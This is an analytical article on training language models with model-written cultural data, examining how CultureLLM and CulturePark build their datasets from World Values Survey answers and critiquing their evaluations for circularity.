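# Synthetic cultural norm data written by language models, and the risk of circularity

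## What is synthetic cultural data, and when is it circular?

Synthetic cultural data consists of questions, answers, norms or dialogues about a culture, written wholly or partly by a language model for use in training. Large language models learn mostly from English text, and their answers about values, manners and customs tend to fit Western countries better than the rest of the world. Some researchers try to correct this by training models further on material about other cultures. Such material is scarce, so they have a language model write it.

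Suppose a developer wants a model that serves people in Jordan better. The developer asks an existing model how Jordanians feel about making their parents proud. The model replies that Jordanians strongly agree that this is a main goal in life, because they see their parents' happiness as a measure of their own success. The developer collects several thousand question-and-reply pairs this way and trains a model on them, without involving any Jordanians at any point.

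The first half of that reply is correct. In 2014, interviewers asked people in Jordan this question for the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2014, Wave 6* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of survey data, gives the raw counts: of 1,195 people who answered, 982 (82%) agreed strongly, 187 agreed, and 26 disagreed or disagreed strongly. But the developer never looked at the survey, and the procedure would have run the same way if the reply had been wrong. The half about parents' happiness is harder to check, because respondents could only choose one of four degrees of agreement and couldn't give their reasons.

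### How one model learns from another model's text

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of what it can state about Jordan comes from that stage. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, usually pairs of a question and a desired answer. Each pair slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired answer more likely. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) put the cost of fine-tuning a model for one culture at $6 using *CultureLLM*, one of the two best-known methods in this field.

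The model that writes the examples is the generator. The model that learns from them is the trained model, which may be a different model or the generator itself. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the training objective in its simplest form. For a question x, the generator produces an answer ŷ, and training looks for the parameters θ of the trained model that maximise the average of

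log p_θ(ŷ | x),

the log-probability that the trained model assigns to the generator's answer. In an ordinary training set a person would have supplied the answer. Here ŷ stands in for a correct answer that nobody has collected, and the objective pushes the trained model towards the generator's mistakes as firmly as towards its correct answers.

The copying is uneven. When Shimabucoro and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on answers to 52,000 prompts that had nothing to do with bias, some models' overall social-bias scores still shifted by as much as 36%. Some trained models became less biased even though their generator scored worse than they did. So a trained model takes on properties that nobody chose to teach it, but it does not become an exact copy of its generator.

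Most methods for making cultural data give the generator a seed to start from, such as a survey question together with a country's typical answer. Many also use a role-play prompt, which tells the generator to answer as a person from a given group. In *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), the other well-known method, the generator plays both Abdul, who comes from "Arabic culture", and Lily, an English speaker who discusses survey questions with him. Apart from the seed, such a prompt gives only a label for the group and no information about its people, so the generator has to fill in Abdul's views from pretraining. Both methods divide cultures by language rather than country, so Abdul is not specifically Jordanian, for example. This is partly because their developers could find tests for Arabic but none for Jordan or Morocco.

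### Why researchers make it

The usual case for synthetic cultural data starts from the imbalance in pretraining text. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present a method from Huawei in *C-Mining*, argue that English-centred text crowds out local knowledge, so models apply dominant norms to local situations. Better prompts help only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. Pretraining a new model on text in another language could supply that knowledge, but this is expensive, and for many cultures there is little text to collect.

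Asking people is slow and expensive too. In most countries the WVS requires at least 1,200 completed interviews with a representative sample of adults. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* describes a South African sample for the current round that is roughly three times the size of those in other participating countries, which the team needed to cover the country's cultural and demographic diversity. A generator can produce many more examples from existing survey data. CulturePark turned 4,100 seeds into 41,000 training examples.

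But if models know little about Jordan because their training text is mostly English, the model generating the data has the same problem. The CultureLLM paper warns that asking a model directly for cultural data could produce wrong results because the model may be culturally biased. This is one reason its method starts from survey answers. Zeng and colleagues describe the risk of a "self-reinforcing loop", in which a generator that expands even a valid seed too far drifts back to dominant Western perspectives.

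### The two questionnaires

This research often uses two questionnaires, both as source material and as tests. The larger is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and a team at the University of Michigan started in 1981. It runs in waves about five years apart and covers family, work, religion, migration, security, science, ethics and politics. Respondents mostly choose answers from a fixed scale. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to that study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page.

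Developers usually reduce these answers to one answer per country, which hides how much people within a country disagree. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists how 1,203 Jordanians answered in 2018 when asked whether having children is a duty towards society. About 51% agreed strongly, 33% agreed, 8% took neither side and 8% disagreed. On the five-point scale those answers average about 1.7, which is closest to "agree", although only a third chose that answer, and the average doesn't show that anyone disagreed. CultureLLM also averages Jordan with Iraq to get its "Arabic" answer, although its developers checked by hand that the countries they combined gave consistent answers.

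National averages are also more informative on some subjects than on others. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?” to “Which Life Domains Are Cultural?”* (2025) used survey answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries to estimate how much of the variation lies between countries rather than within them. Religious values and attitudes to sexuality differed considerably between countries. Views of science and technology differed much less, so a seed on science will probably teach a model little that is specific to Jordan.

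The other questionnaire is the Values Survey Module 2013, or VSM 2013, which comes from the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Hofstede described national cultures with a few numerical dimensions, originally on the basis of surveys of IBM employees. There are now six:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal
- individualism, as opposed to collectivism
- masculinity, meaning a preference for achievement and material reward
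- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term orientation
- indulgence, as opposed to restraint

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions on these dimensions, four for each, and six about the respondent. Many concern work: how important it is to have a boss one can respect, or whether employees should ever break a company rule. A formula turns the mean answers, on scales from 1 to 5, into a score for each dimension. For power distance it is

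35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C,

where m7 is the mean answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that moves scores into a convenient range or lines them up with older data. Only means enter the formula. A country where everybody answers 3 and a country that splits evenly between 1 and 5 would receive the same score.

Researchers who test language models with the VSM 2013 typically have the model answer the questions, then compute the model's six scores and measure their distance from Hofstede's published scores for a country. This goes beyond the survey's intended use, because a language model is not a sample of respondents. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts the survey to comparing matched groups of respondents from two or more societies, and rules out using it for individuals or single countries.

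The instrument also performs poorly with human respondents. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of the six scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries. The country scores correlated only weakly with Hofstede's published ones: 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Answers to the questions within each scale were not consistent with one another either. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, is usually expected to be at least 0.7, but it was 0.04 for individualism and negative for power distance. Most of the respondents were students, which may account for part of the mismatch, though restricting the analysis to young female students to make the national groups more alike barely improved the results. A model can therefore come close to Hofstede's scores for a country without answering the questions as people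 there would today.

### Circular data and circular tests

Training data is circular when its cultural content comes from the answers a model's pretraining already disposes it to give, rather than from the culture. The Jordanian example is circular even though its main answer was right. It adds no new evidence about Jordan, so the model's errors pass into the data along with its correct answers.

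Test circularity is a fault in the evaluation that occurs when the test shares its survey, construction method or judge with the training data. A good score is then weak evidence that the model's answers reflect the culture. The judge is often another language model that scores the trained model's answers.

Circular data and circular tests can occur separately. Suppose a developer trains a model on the generator's unaided opinions about Jordan, then compares the model's answers with a new survey of Jordanians that played no part in the training. The data is circular, but the test can still expose the generator's mistakes. If the developer instead trains on real Jordanian survey answers and tests the model on reworded versions of the same questions, the test is circular even though the data comes from Jordanians, because a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers.

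CultureLLM's evaluation includes both kinds of test. For one test, GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the same seven survey topics that the seeds came from. It had also written the reworded questions in the training data. The developers used Google's Gemini Pro as the judge because they thought GPT-4 might favour models from its own family. The rest of the evaluation uses 59 existing test sets, most of which rely on human labels for material such as offensive comments or spam. These test sets are independent of the WVS and GPT-4, but they don't directly measure what people in a culture value. A model could get better at spotting abusive Arabic tweets without learning anything about Jordanian families.

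### Where the facts come from

Facts about a culture can enter synthetic data by four routes:

- Survey answers, when a seed includes what people in the country told interviewers.
- Outside text, when the generator works from documents. C-Mining, for instance, finds its seeds in Wikipedia articles in several languages, looking for concepts that have no close counterpart in other languages.
- Human checking, when people who know the culture correct or reject what the generator wrote. The checkers' task matters here. CultureLLM's 50 human raters, whom the developers chose for their English, judged whether a reworded question kept its meaning, and this brings in no knowledge of any culture.
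- The generator's pretraining, which supplies everything else.

Only the generator's pretraining creates a risk of circularity. Survey answers can be out of date, Wikipedia articles can be written by outsiders, and checkers can be careless, but those errors come from outside the model, and a developer can trace them.

A single training example often combines several routes. The reply in the Jordanian case above follows a real example from CulturePark, which reads "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success." The survey supplied the first two words and language models wrote the other eleven, but nothing in the example marks where the survey stops. Calling such a dataset "based on the World Values Survey" is accurate, but the description doesn't show how much of the content the survey determined.

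### What the training can change

A fine-tuned model that scores higher on a cultural test may have improved in any of three ways, which are easy to confuse.

The model may have gained new cultural knowledge, in which case it can now give a fact about Jordan that it could not have given before, however carefully a user asked.

Or the fine-tuned model may make better use of knowledge it already had. The original model might have known how Jordanians regard their parents but failed to apply this when a Jordanian user asked for advice. The CultureLLM paper describes a possible example. The original GPT-3.5, now a very old model, tended to weigh several perspectives and urge respect for everyone, while the fine-tuned versions mostly gave a clear opinion.

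The same change could also be plain instruction following. CultureLLM rewrote survey questions to demand a number from 1 to 4 and allow only one choice. A model trained on such questions will commit to an answer more readily, which raises its score on many tests whatever the culture. This would fit the paper's finding that fine-tuning on cultural opinions sometimes improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of general reasoning and language tasks. Li and colleagues suggest a hidden relation between cultural data and general ability. Practice at giving short, definite answers seems at least as likely an explanation, though the result does not settle the question.

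The distinction matters because circular data can plausibly produce the second and third of these improvements, but it can only add knowledge the generator already had. Two comparisons help tell the improvements apart. A developer can question the original model thoroughly before training, using role-play prompts and varied wording, to find out what it already knew. The developer can also fine-tune a control copy on the same questions with another country's answers. If the control copy improves just as much on the Jordanian test, the Jordanian answers did not produce the gain.

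## How does CultureLLM turn fifty survey questions into training data?

The answers in CultureLLM's training data come from World Values Survey interviews, and GPT-4 only rewrites the questions. Li and colleagues released the method in February 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. The method has few enough steps that we can follow one question through all of them.

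### Choosing the questions

Li and colleagues used 50 of the survey's 294 questions. They wanted to cover as many topics as possible with questions that a language model could answer clearly. They consulted several cultural experts and some language models, and kept the questions on which both had the same confidence. They don't explain how they measured confidence, but because models helped choose the questions, they influenced the data before GPT-4 rewrote anything. This process presumably excluded questions that experts found easy and models found hard, although a model has the most to learn from the survey's answers to those questions.

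The 50 questions cover seven topics: social values, religion, ethics, science and technology, security, migration and politics. Only two concern religious values, which differ strongly between countries. Nine concern the conduct of elections, such as whether officials count votes fairly, and seven concern crime and disorder in the respondent's neighbourhood. Those sixteen questions are hardly about values. If people in one country report frequent robberies nearby, a model trained on their answer learns a claim about street crime there, not what people consider right or polite.

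Li and colleagues then put each item into the forced-choice format by hand.

### From one question to ten

The notation is short. Let x be a question, d a culture and y^d that culture's answer. Every culture gets the same questions, so only the answers distinguish one culture's seeds from another's. On whether men make better political leaders than women, for example, y^d is "disagree" when d is English and "strongly agree" when d is Arabic. The method turns each seed (x, y^d) into new pairs (x′, y^d), in which the question has changed and the answer has not. Fine-tuning then looks for the model f* with the smallest average error over the seeds and the new pairs together:

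f* = arg min_f E[ℓ(f(x), y^d)],

where x now stands for original and rewritten questions alike, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the survey's.

GPT-4 writes the new questions in two stages. In the first, a prompt asks it for several sentences that have different structures but the same meaning as the original. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, converts the original and each rewrite into a list of numbers called an embedding. A filter keeps a rewrite t only if

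cos(P(t), P(x)) > 0.8,

where P is BERT's embedding and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. This leaves five rewrites of each question.

In the second stage, a software library finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each rewrite, which turns it into a template with gaps. GPT-4 suggests synonyms that suit the context, and the program inserts some of them at random. After another pass through the filter, each template yields two finished questions. The total for each culture is

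50 questions × 5 templates × 2 versions = 500 generated examples,

plus the 50 seeds.

One of the survey statements is about making one's parents proud. According to IHSN, Jordanians averaged 1.2 on it in 2014, on a scale where 1 means "agree strongly". CultureLLM uses a later wave and includes Iraq in the average, but its Arabic answer is probably "strongly agree" as well. One of GPT-4's rewrites of the statement is about "making my parents dignified", and another is about a goal "to bring vanity to my parents". The second rewrite becomes a template that begins "The [x] to bring [x] to my parents", with two more gaps further on. The program uses this template to produce one question about bringing pride to one's parents and another about the hope of bringing them vanity.

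Li and colleagues give all of these as examples of questions with the same meaning, but the one about making parents vain has a different meaning, because vanity is a fault. Interviewers asked people in Jordan and Iraq about making their parents proud, and the reworded question is still paired with the answer they gave. Reusing an answer works only if the new question means the same as the original. The filter is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, because only one word in a long sentence is wrong, and BERT tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts.

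To check whether the generated questions kept the meaning of their seeds, Li and colleagues had 50 people aged 22 to 26, with degrees or coursework in English, compare 100 of them with the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant minor variations in wording with the same core meaning, their average rating was 4.60. GPT-4, which had helped write the questions, rated them 4.99, and Gemini Pro rated them 4.93. The paper reports an overall similarity above 96.5%, which combines the human ratings with those of the two models. The human ratings alone come to 92%.

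Most of the rewrites are probably sound, and "vanity" may be an unusually bad one, but the ratings cover only the wording of the questions, not whether the answers are true.

### One answer for a whole culture

The average of the answers from Jordan and Iraq stands for "Arabic", and the average from Mexico and Argentina stands for "Spanish". In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues listed this choice of representative countries as a limitation that might introduce bias. The published version drops that limitation but adds that countries whose answers differ widely may need separate models in future.

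Averaging also hides disagreement within a country. In 2017, according to IHSN, 29.7% of American respondents agreed strongly that making their parents proud had been a main goal, 49.9% agreed, 17.2% disagreed and 2.8% disagreed strongly. The average is about 1.9, which is closest to "agree". If CultureLLM's "English" answer is this average, the model is trained on "agree" for the original question and ten rewrites, with no sign that a fifth of Americans disagreed. Averaging also shrinks the contrast with Jordan. The share of Jordanians who agreed strongly in 2014 was nearly three times the American share, but in the training data the two cultures would be only one step apart on the answer scale.

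The loss is smaller where people mostly agree. In 2018, 91% of Jordanians told interviewers they were very proud of their nationality, according to IHSN, so a single answer would describe them fairly well.

CultureLLM uses 450 survey answers, 50 for each of nine cultures, but the survey can support much finer data. *WorldValuesBench*, a test built from the same survey, has more than 20 million examples from 94,728 respondents. Each example pairs a question and one person's background with that person's answer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full spread of a population's answers with the spread of a model's, so a model that always replied "agree" for Americans would do badly.

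### Why GPT-4 does not write the answers

Li and colleagues decided against the simpler method of asking GPT-4 for new cultural questions and answers together. It risked cultural bias, and they expected the output to become repetitive because only the prompt would control its quality.

Keeping the survey's answers protects the data from the generator's bias. Suppose GPT-4 would wrongly say that most Koreans want local workers to get priority when jobs are scarce. CultureLLM takes the answer from the survey, so this error cannot become a training answer. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it in the survey tables. The trained model can even learn things from the data that GPT-4 gets wrong. In this respect CultureLLM largely avoids data circularity, while later methods that let the generator write opinions lose this protection.

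The drawback is that each example contains only a question and a choice from a scale, with no reasons and no situation in which someone acts on the opinion. The data also holds only 50 answers about each culture, however many rewrites GPT-4 supplies.

The training text is entirely in English. Li and colleagues tried translating it into the local languages, but models trained on the translations did worse. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5's stronger command of English.

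### The main tests

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 separately on each culture's data. They also trained a combined model, CultureLLM-One, on all nine datasets, with an instruction such as "You are an Arabic chatbot" marking each example's culture. They compared these models with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which date from the same period. All of these models are now obsolete, and a newer model that starts with more cultural knowledge might gain less from the same 50 answers.

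The main evaluation uses 59 existing test sets with 68,607 items in total. In nearly all of them, the model has to classify a piece of text, for instance as hateful or threatening. Li and colleagues label these results "content moderation tasks" in their conference slides.

Scores are mostly macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's detections that were right with the share of true cases it found, and macro F1 averages this over the labels. On average, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and did about as well as GPT-4. CultureLLM-One beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%. These gains seem to be in percentage points, since Li and colleagues report a 5.6% gain for a later Greek model whose scores rose from 0.477 to 0.520 on one test and from 0.377 to 0.446 on another, an average rise of 0.056.

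The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. They report an average gain of 2.17%, while their results by culture show a rise from 0.391 to 0.409, or 1.8 points.

The CultureLLM paper also compares its method with adding a Wikipedia passage to the prompt, which requires no training. CultureLLM did 7.94% better, but the passages were poorly suited to the tests. The Portuguese passage covers the Visigoths and Portugal's medieval castles, which seem unlikely to help a model recognise insults in the Portuguese test comments, taken from Brazilian social media.

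### Do these tests measure culture?

The moderation tests are independent of GPT-4, so they would not reward the training for merely teaching GPT-3.5 to sound like GPT-4.

Some of the test sets have little to do with cultural norms. One Turkish test consists of 825 emails to be sorted into spam and normal mail, and a Chinese one covers spam in text messages and product reviews. One of the six test sets used for Korean consists of Reddit posts in English. The hate speech and insult tests are more relevant, because offensiveness depends partly on local norms. Perhaps the closest is CValues, a Chinese benchmark for the values of language models, though it focuses on safety and responsibility.

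Li and colleagues connect survey opinions with these tasks by citing a theory from social psychology that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. If this also holds for models, a model that has learned a culture's opinions should judge comments more as members of that culture would. But the theory is about people, who usually hold many related attitudes. The experiment therefore has to establish whether a model that has learned to answer "strongly agree" to a question about working mothers will then judge insults differently.

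A simpler possible explanation for the results is that the models learned to commit to an answer. The test prompts require a label, such as "OFF" or "NOT_OFF", with no explanation. Li and colleagues observed that the original GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't determine the intention behind a sentence without context. Training on 550 forced choices could remove this hesitation regardless of which country the answers came from.

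The results across cultures are mixed. Li and colleagues report that their GPT-3.5 models did best on English, Chinese and Spanish cultures. If the training mainly corrected a Western bias, American English should have gained little. The Llama-2 results fit that expectation better, since English gained only 1.1 points, although Turkish gained even less.

Korean showed no obvious improvement with GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the base models' training data contained too little about Korean culture. That may be right, but the method is meant to solve that problem.

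CultureLLM's test for damage to general abilities gives a rough sense of how much fine-tuning can move scores for reasons unrelated to culture. Before training, Llama-2 scored 51.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. Afterwards, the nine culture-specific versions scored between 48.8 (English) and 56.6 (Chinese). These versions had the same seed questions and differed in the survey answers, which should have no bearing on logic puzzles. The average cultural gain of 1.8 points is small compared with this spread of nearly eight points. The gain could still be real, because an average over nine models and 59 tests is steadier than any one model's score, but repeated training runs with different random settings would make it more convincing.

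Li and colleagues do not report training a model on Mexican and Argentine answers and giving it the Arabic tests, which would have been a direct check.

### What the rewrites add

Li and colleagues also tested how much each step contributes. Fine-tuning on only the 50 original seeds helped on some tasks and hurt on others, including the Korean ones. Adding GPT-4's rewrites improved results on most tasks, and swapping in synonyms helped further.

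All three versions of the data contain the same 50 answers, so the additional gain cannot come from new facts about a culture. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from the varied wording. Language models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded, and training on many wordings of the same question should make the answer depend less on any one of them. The amount of training may also matter. If the models made the same number of passes through their data, the one with 550 examples received eleven times as much training as the one with 50.

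Li and colleagues added 0, 100, 500 or 1,000 generated rewrites to the seeds. Most scores rose up to 500, but scores on every task were worse at 1,000. They suspect overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. Because they tested only four sizes, the best number could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000.

They looked for the cause in the variety of the data, using a measure called diversity gain:

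d_gain = (1/M) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖.

This measure averages the distance from each of M generated examples x_i to its most similar original example x_j, where f is again an embedding. It was highest at 500 examples, where the test scores also peaked. However, new wording of any kind raises it, so a question about vanity would count as more diverse than a faithful question about pride.

### The open-ended questions

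The other main test, with GPT-4's 65 open-ended questions, comes closer to cultural opinion. Both the original and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered them, and Gemini Pro chose the answer that was "more socially aligned" with the culture. The score is

(wins for the fine-tuned model − wins for GPT-3.5) / 65,

so zero means a draw. The fine-tuned model scored above zero for eight of the nine cultures. The exception was Turkish, at −0.062. The table turns these scores back into numbers of questions and sets them beside the Llama-2 results on the moderation tests.

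| Culture | Moderation and related test sets | Llama-2's gain on them, in points | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5's lead on 65 open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Bengali | 6 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Chinese | 3 | 3.2 | 14 |
| English | 6 | 1.1 | 32 |
| German | 5 | 2.9 | 30 |
| Korean | 6 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 1.6 | 37 |
| Spanish | 11 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Turkish | 7 | 0.4 | −4 |

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. If Gemini Pro had chosen at random, the lead would have had a standard deviation of about eight questions. The Turkish result is well within that range, and the leads of 14 for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish could also be luck. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the leads of 30 or more.

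The largest lead is for Korean, the culture in which GPT-3.5 showed no obvious improvement on the moderation tests. Scores on the two kinds of test evidently depend on different things. Directness is again a likely reason, since a judge looking for the more culturally aligned of two answers may well choose the one that takes a position, even if that position is wrong for the culture. No Koreans compared the answers, so this remains possible.

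### The appendix on correlation

Li and colleagues say that the improvement does not come from the survey seeds, and they cite as evidence an appendix on the correlation between the tests and the World Values Survey. The appendix contains no correlation figures. It gives reasons why the survey might be relevant to each task. For hate speech, the survey records attitudes towards minorities, and for spam, attitudes towards technology and privacy. If anything, these are reasons to expect that the seeds did contribute.

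Li and colleagues may have meant only that the tests don't repeat the survey questions, which is plainly true of tests made of tweets and emails. Taken literally, the claim would undermine their method, because the survey answers are the only deliberately cultural content in the training data. The most obvious other explanation for the improvement would be practice in giving definite answers. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) re-examined this kind of training and found that it improved the detection of offensive language but tended to make the models for different cultures behave more alike.

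## How does CulturePark use role-played conversations to write norms?

CulturePark, released later in 2024 by an overlapping team, uses a language model to supply the reasons missing from CultureLLM's survey answers. Li and colleagues thought CultureLLM's reworded questions were too similar and expected a conversation between speakers from two cultures to produce more varied material. Each culture's assigned attitude still comes from the survey. GPT-3.5 writes nearly everything else in the training text, with some editing by GPT-4.

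### Setting up the conversation

GPT-3.5-Turbo plays both speakers. One is the main contact, an American called Lily in the published examples, and the other is a delegate from one of eight cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish. Each culture has a male and a female delegate, such as Abdul and Fatima for Arabic. All the conversations are in English because the researchers think models role-play best in that language.

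The conversations start from 4,100 seeds taken from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Pew is an American polling organisation that asks people in many countries about politics, religion, technology and other public questions. The number of seeds ranges from 250 for Chinese to 650 for Bengali, whereas CultureLLM used 50 per culture. CulturePark's models mostly beat CultureLLM's, which could be due to the conversations, to learning from at least five times as many survey answers, or to both.

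Each conversation opens with a survey statement and a request for opinions and reasons. Long exchanges between models tend to become repetitive, so Li and colleagues use scripted follow-up prompts to ask the delegate, for instance, whether Lily is right or whether anything else in the delegate's culture is relevant to the subject. They also use a second style, free chat, in which the two roles keep answering each other.

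The design draws on cognitive conflict theory, the idea that disagreement makes people think harder about a question. Abdul can't change his mind under the prompt, though people who disagree normally can.

### Holding Abdul to the survey answer

The opening prompt introduces Abdul as "an Arabian boy" and Lily as an American girl. It then gives Abdul an attitude from the survey, such as strong agreement with the goal of making his parents proud, and adds that everything he says should conform to it. Li and colleagues call this self-calibration, although the correction comes from the survey, not the model.

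CulturePark illustrates the instruction's effect with the statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay. The paper reports that Arab respondents strongly agree with this. With the instruction, Abdul also agrees, and argues that the children of working mothers lack emotional support and supervision. Without it, he first argues that a mother's job is good for her children because it brings in money and sets her daughters an example of independence. Lily then says she has a different opinion, but gives much the same one.

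When GPT-3.5 was given only a cultural label, its answer contradicted the Arab opinion it was supposed to represent. The survey answer corrected Abdul's attitude, but his reasons about emotional support and supervision still come from the same model, with nothing similar to correct them.

One pair of dialogues can't show how often GPT-3.5 produces contradictions when given the label alone. Running all 450 Arabic seeds without the instruction and counting the contradictions would have measured this, but CulturePark reports no such count.

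### From a dialogue to a training example

GPT-4 extracts the opinions from the delegate's side of each dialogue as short sentences. It compares each sentence with the seed and decides whether the two agree, contradict each other or are unrelated. The program keeps the sentences that agree, drops the unrelated ones, and has the contradictory ones rewritten before checking them again.

Many of the remaining sentences are similar, so a clustering algorithm sorts them by their embeddings into at most ten groups, and the program picks one sentence at random from each group. Each chosen sentence becomes a first-person answer to the survey question in a finished example.

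The check compares each claim only with the survey answer in the seed, though Li and colleagues call it factual verification. A false claim about Arab customs passes if it supports the attitude in that answer. If Abdul said that some young Arabs now put their own plans before their parents' wishes, he might well be right, but GPT-4 would probably have to rewrite or discard the remark. The filter leaves up to ten reasons supporting each attitude and none against it.

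The reported quantities don't quite fit this procedure. Li and colleagues give 41,000 as both the number of dialogues and the number of examples after refinement, with one example per dialogue, which would mean the refinement removed nothing overall. Their figures for each culture show exactly ten generated items per seed, which would make more sense if the program kept ten sentences from the material on each seed. GPT-3.5 may therefore have generated far fewer than 41,000 conversations.

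GPT-4 also sorted the dataset by content, classing about 60% as beliefs, 30% as norms and 11% as customs. Only 7.5% of the norms, or roughly 900 of the dataset's 41,000 items, were prescriptive, meaning that they state what people ought to do. The dataset therefore consists mainly of opinions with reasons attached and contains few rules of conduct.

### Which words come from the survey

The paper's main example is a dialogue about making one's parents proud. The table traces its contents to their origin.

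| Content | Where it appears | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Making one's parents proud as a main goal in life | Opening question | Survey |
| Strong agreement | Abdul's instructions | Survey |
| Family is of paramount importance | Abdul's lines | GPT-3.5 |
| Americans stress individuality and personal achievement | Lily's lines | GPT-3.5 |
| People should balance family expectations and personal happiness | Lily's lines | GPT-3.5 |
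| *Sabr*, meaning resilience and faith in difficult times | Extracted opinion | GPT-3.5, summarised by GPT-4 |
| Parents' happiness counts as one's own success | Extracted opinion | GPT-3.5, summarised by GPT-4 |

Some of the model's additions are plausible. *Sabr*, for example, is a real Islamic virtue, although not all Arabs are Muslims and the survey question doesn't mention it. In the published diagram, the sentence about *sabr* appears before the check against the seed but not after it, presumably because GPT-4 classified it as irrelevant to parental pride. If so, the filter removed the most culturally specific idea in the example and kept remarks about family that would suit many cultures.

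In the survey, nearly 80% of Americans agreed with the statement. The prompt doesn't give Lily a survey answer, though, and GPT-3.5 has her argue for American individualism instead. She accepts that Americans want to make their parents proud, but says they define success by personal fulfilment.

GPT-4 extracts only the delegate's opinions for the training data, so Lily's lines are left out. They still affect the data because Abdul's later lines are replies to hers. He has to defend his view against an American who is probably more individualistic than most Americans in the survey.

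### Sentences about "the Arabian"

GPT-4 phrases the extracted opinions as statements about a type of person: "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success." Linguists call such a sentence a generic. It describes a kind without specifying how many members fit the description, so exceptions don't refute it. For example, "Tigers have stripes" is true even if one tiger has none.

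Surveys record how many people hold each view, but CulturePark, like CultureLLM, reduces the results to one attitude per culture. It generalizes further when GPT-4 turns a remark that GPT-3.5 wrote for one fictional character into a claim about Arabs in general.

The finished examples are in the first person again. The training data may include ten such answers to one question, each giving a different reason for the same opinion. They read like replies from ten people who agree, but GPT-3.5 wrote all of them while playing a delegate from the same culture.

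### What each step adds to the scores

The main tests resemble CultureLLM's and consist of 41 content moderation test sets with 48,895 items. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. Li and colleagues stress that GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4, generated the data. But GPT-4 also influenced the data, because it selected and partly rewrote the opinions.

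The researchers also generated a version of the data with GPT-4, and models trained on it did only slightly better. If these tests depended much on whether Abdul's reasons were true, we would expect data from a more knowledgeable model to improve the results more.

CulturePark measures the effect of each refinement step for four cultures. The table gives average F1 scores, except in its last row, which shows how many times training went through the data for each culture's model.

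| | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before training | .370 | .542 | .448 | .593 |
| Trained on extracted opinions | .451 | .622 | .636 | .594 |
| With the check against the seed | .486 | .635 | .678 | .604 |
| With near-duplicates removed | .514 | .644 | .692 | .603 |
| Passes through the data | 12 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every step is effective. This holds for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese, where the unfiltered opinions account for more than half of the total gain and the later steps add the rest. It hardly holds for Portuguese, where the score rose by one point in total and fell by a tenth of a point when the program removed near-duplicates.

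The table doesn't include a model trained on the survey answers alone, so the Arabic gain of 14 points could come from Abdul's reasons or from the 450 survey answers they accompany. Practice in giving definite answers could also explain part of the gain, as with CultureLLM, because the tests require a label with no explanation and CulturePark's examples begin with a definite choice.

Li and colleagues also adjusted the number of training passes separately for each culture to improve performance, and they don't say which scores they used to choose it. If they used the test scores, the reported results are somewhat too high. The three cultures with large gains had six or more passes, while Portuguese had three, so some of the difference between cultures may reflect the amount of training.

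The tests represent some cultures better than others. Chinese, which gained the most, has only two test sets, one for spam and one for biased remarks in dialogue. The Korean tests again include English posts from Reddit.

### The comparison with CultureBank

CultureBank is a collection of cultural descriptions that its developers drew from TikTok and Reddit. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it and compared the result with their own Arabic and Korean models. This comparison is directly relevant to circularity because it tests reasons that a model invented against material that began with people's posts.

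CulturePark scored higher than CultureBank on all four tests. For Arabic, it scored .558 on hate speech and .735 on offensive language, against .540 and .642 for CultureBank. For Korean, it scored .647 on abusive language and .640 on hate speech, against .635 and .522.

Two of the averages printed with these results are wrong. The paper gives CulturePark's Arabic average as .602, but the two scores average .647, so its lead over CultureBank is about 5.5 points, not the 1.1 calculated from the printed averages. The paper also gives an average of .560 for EEVE, a Korean language model in the same comparison, but its scores of .364 and .437 average .401. Both errors make CulturePark look worse than it was, and correcting them leaves it in first place.

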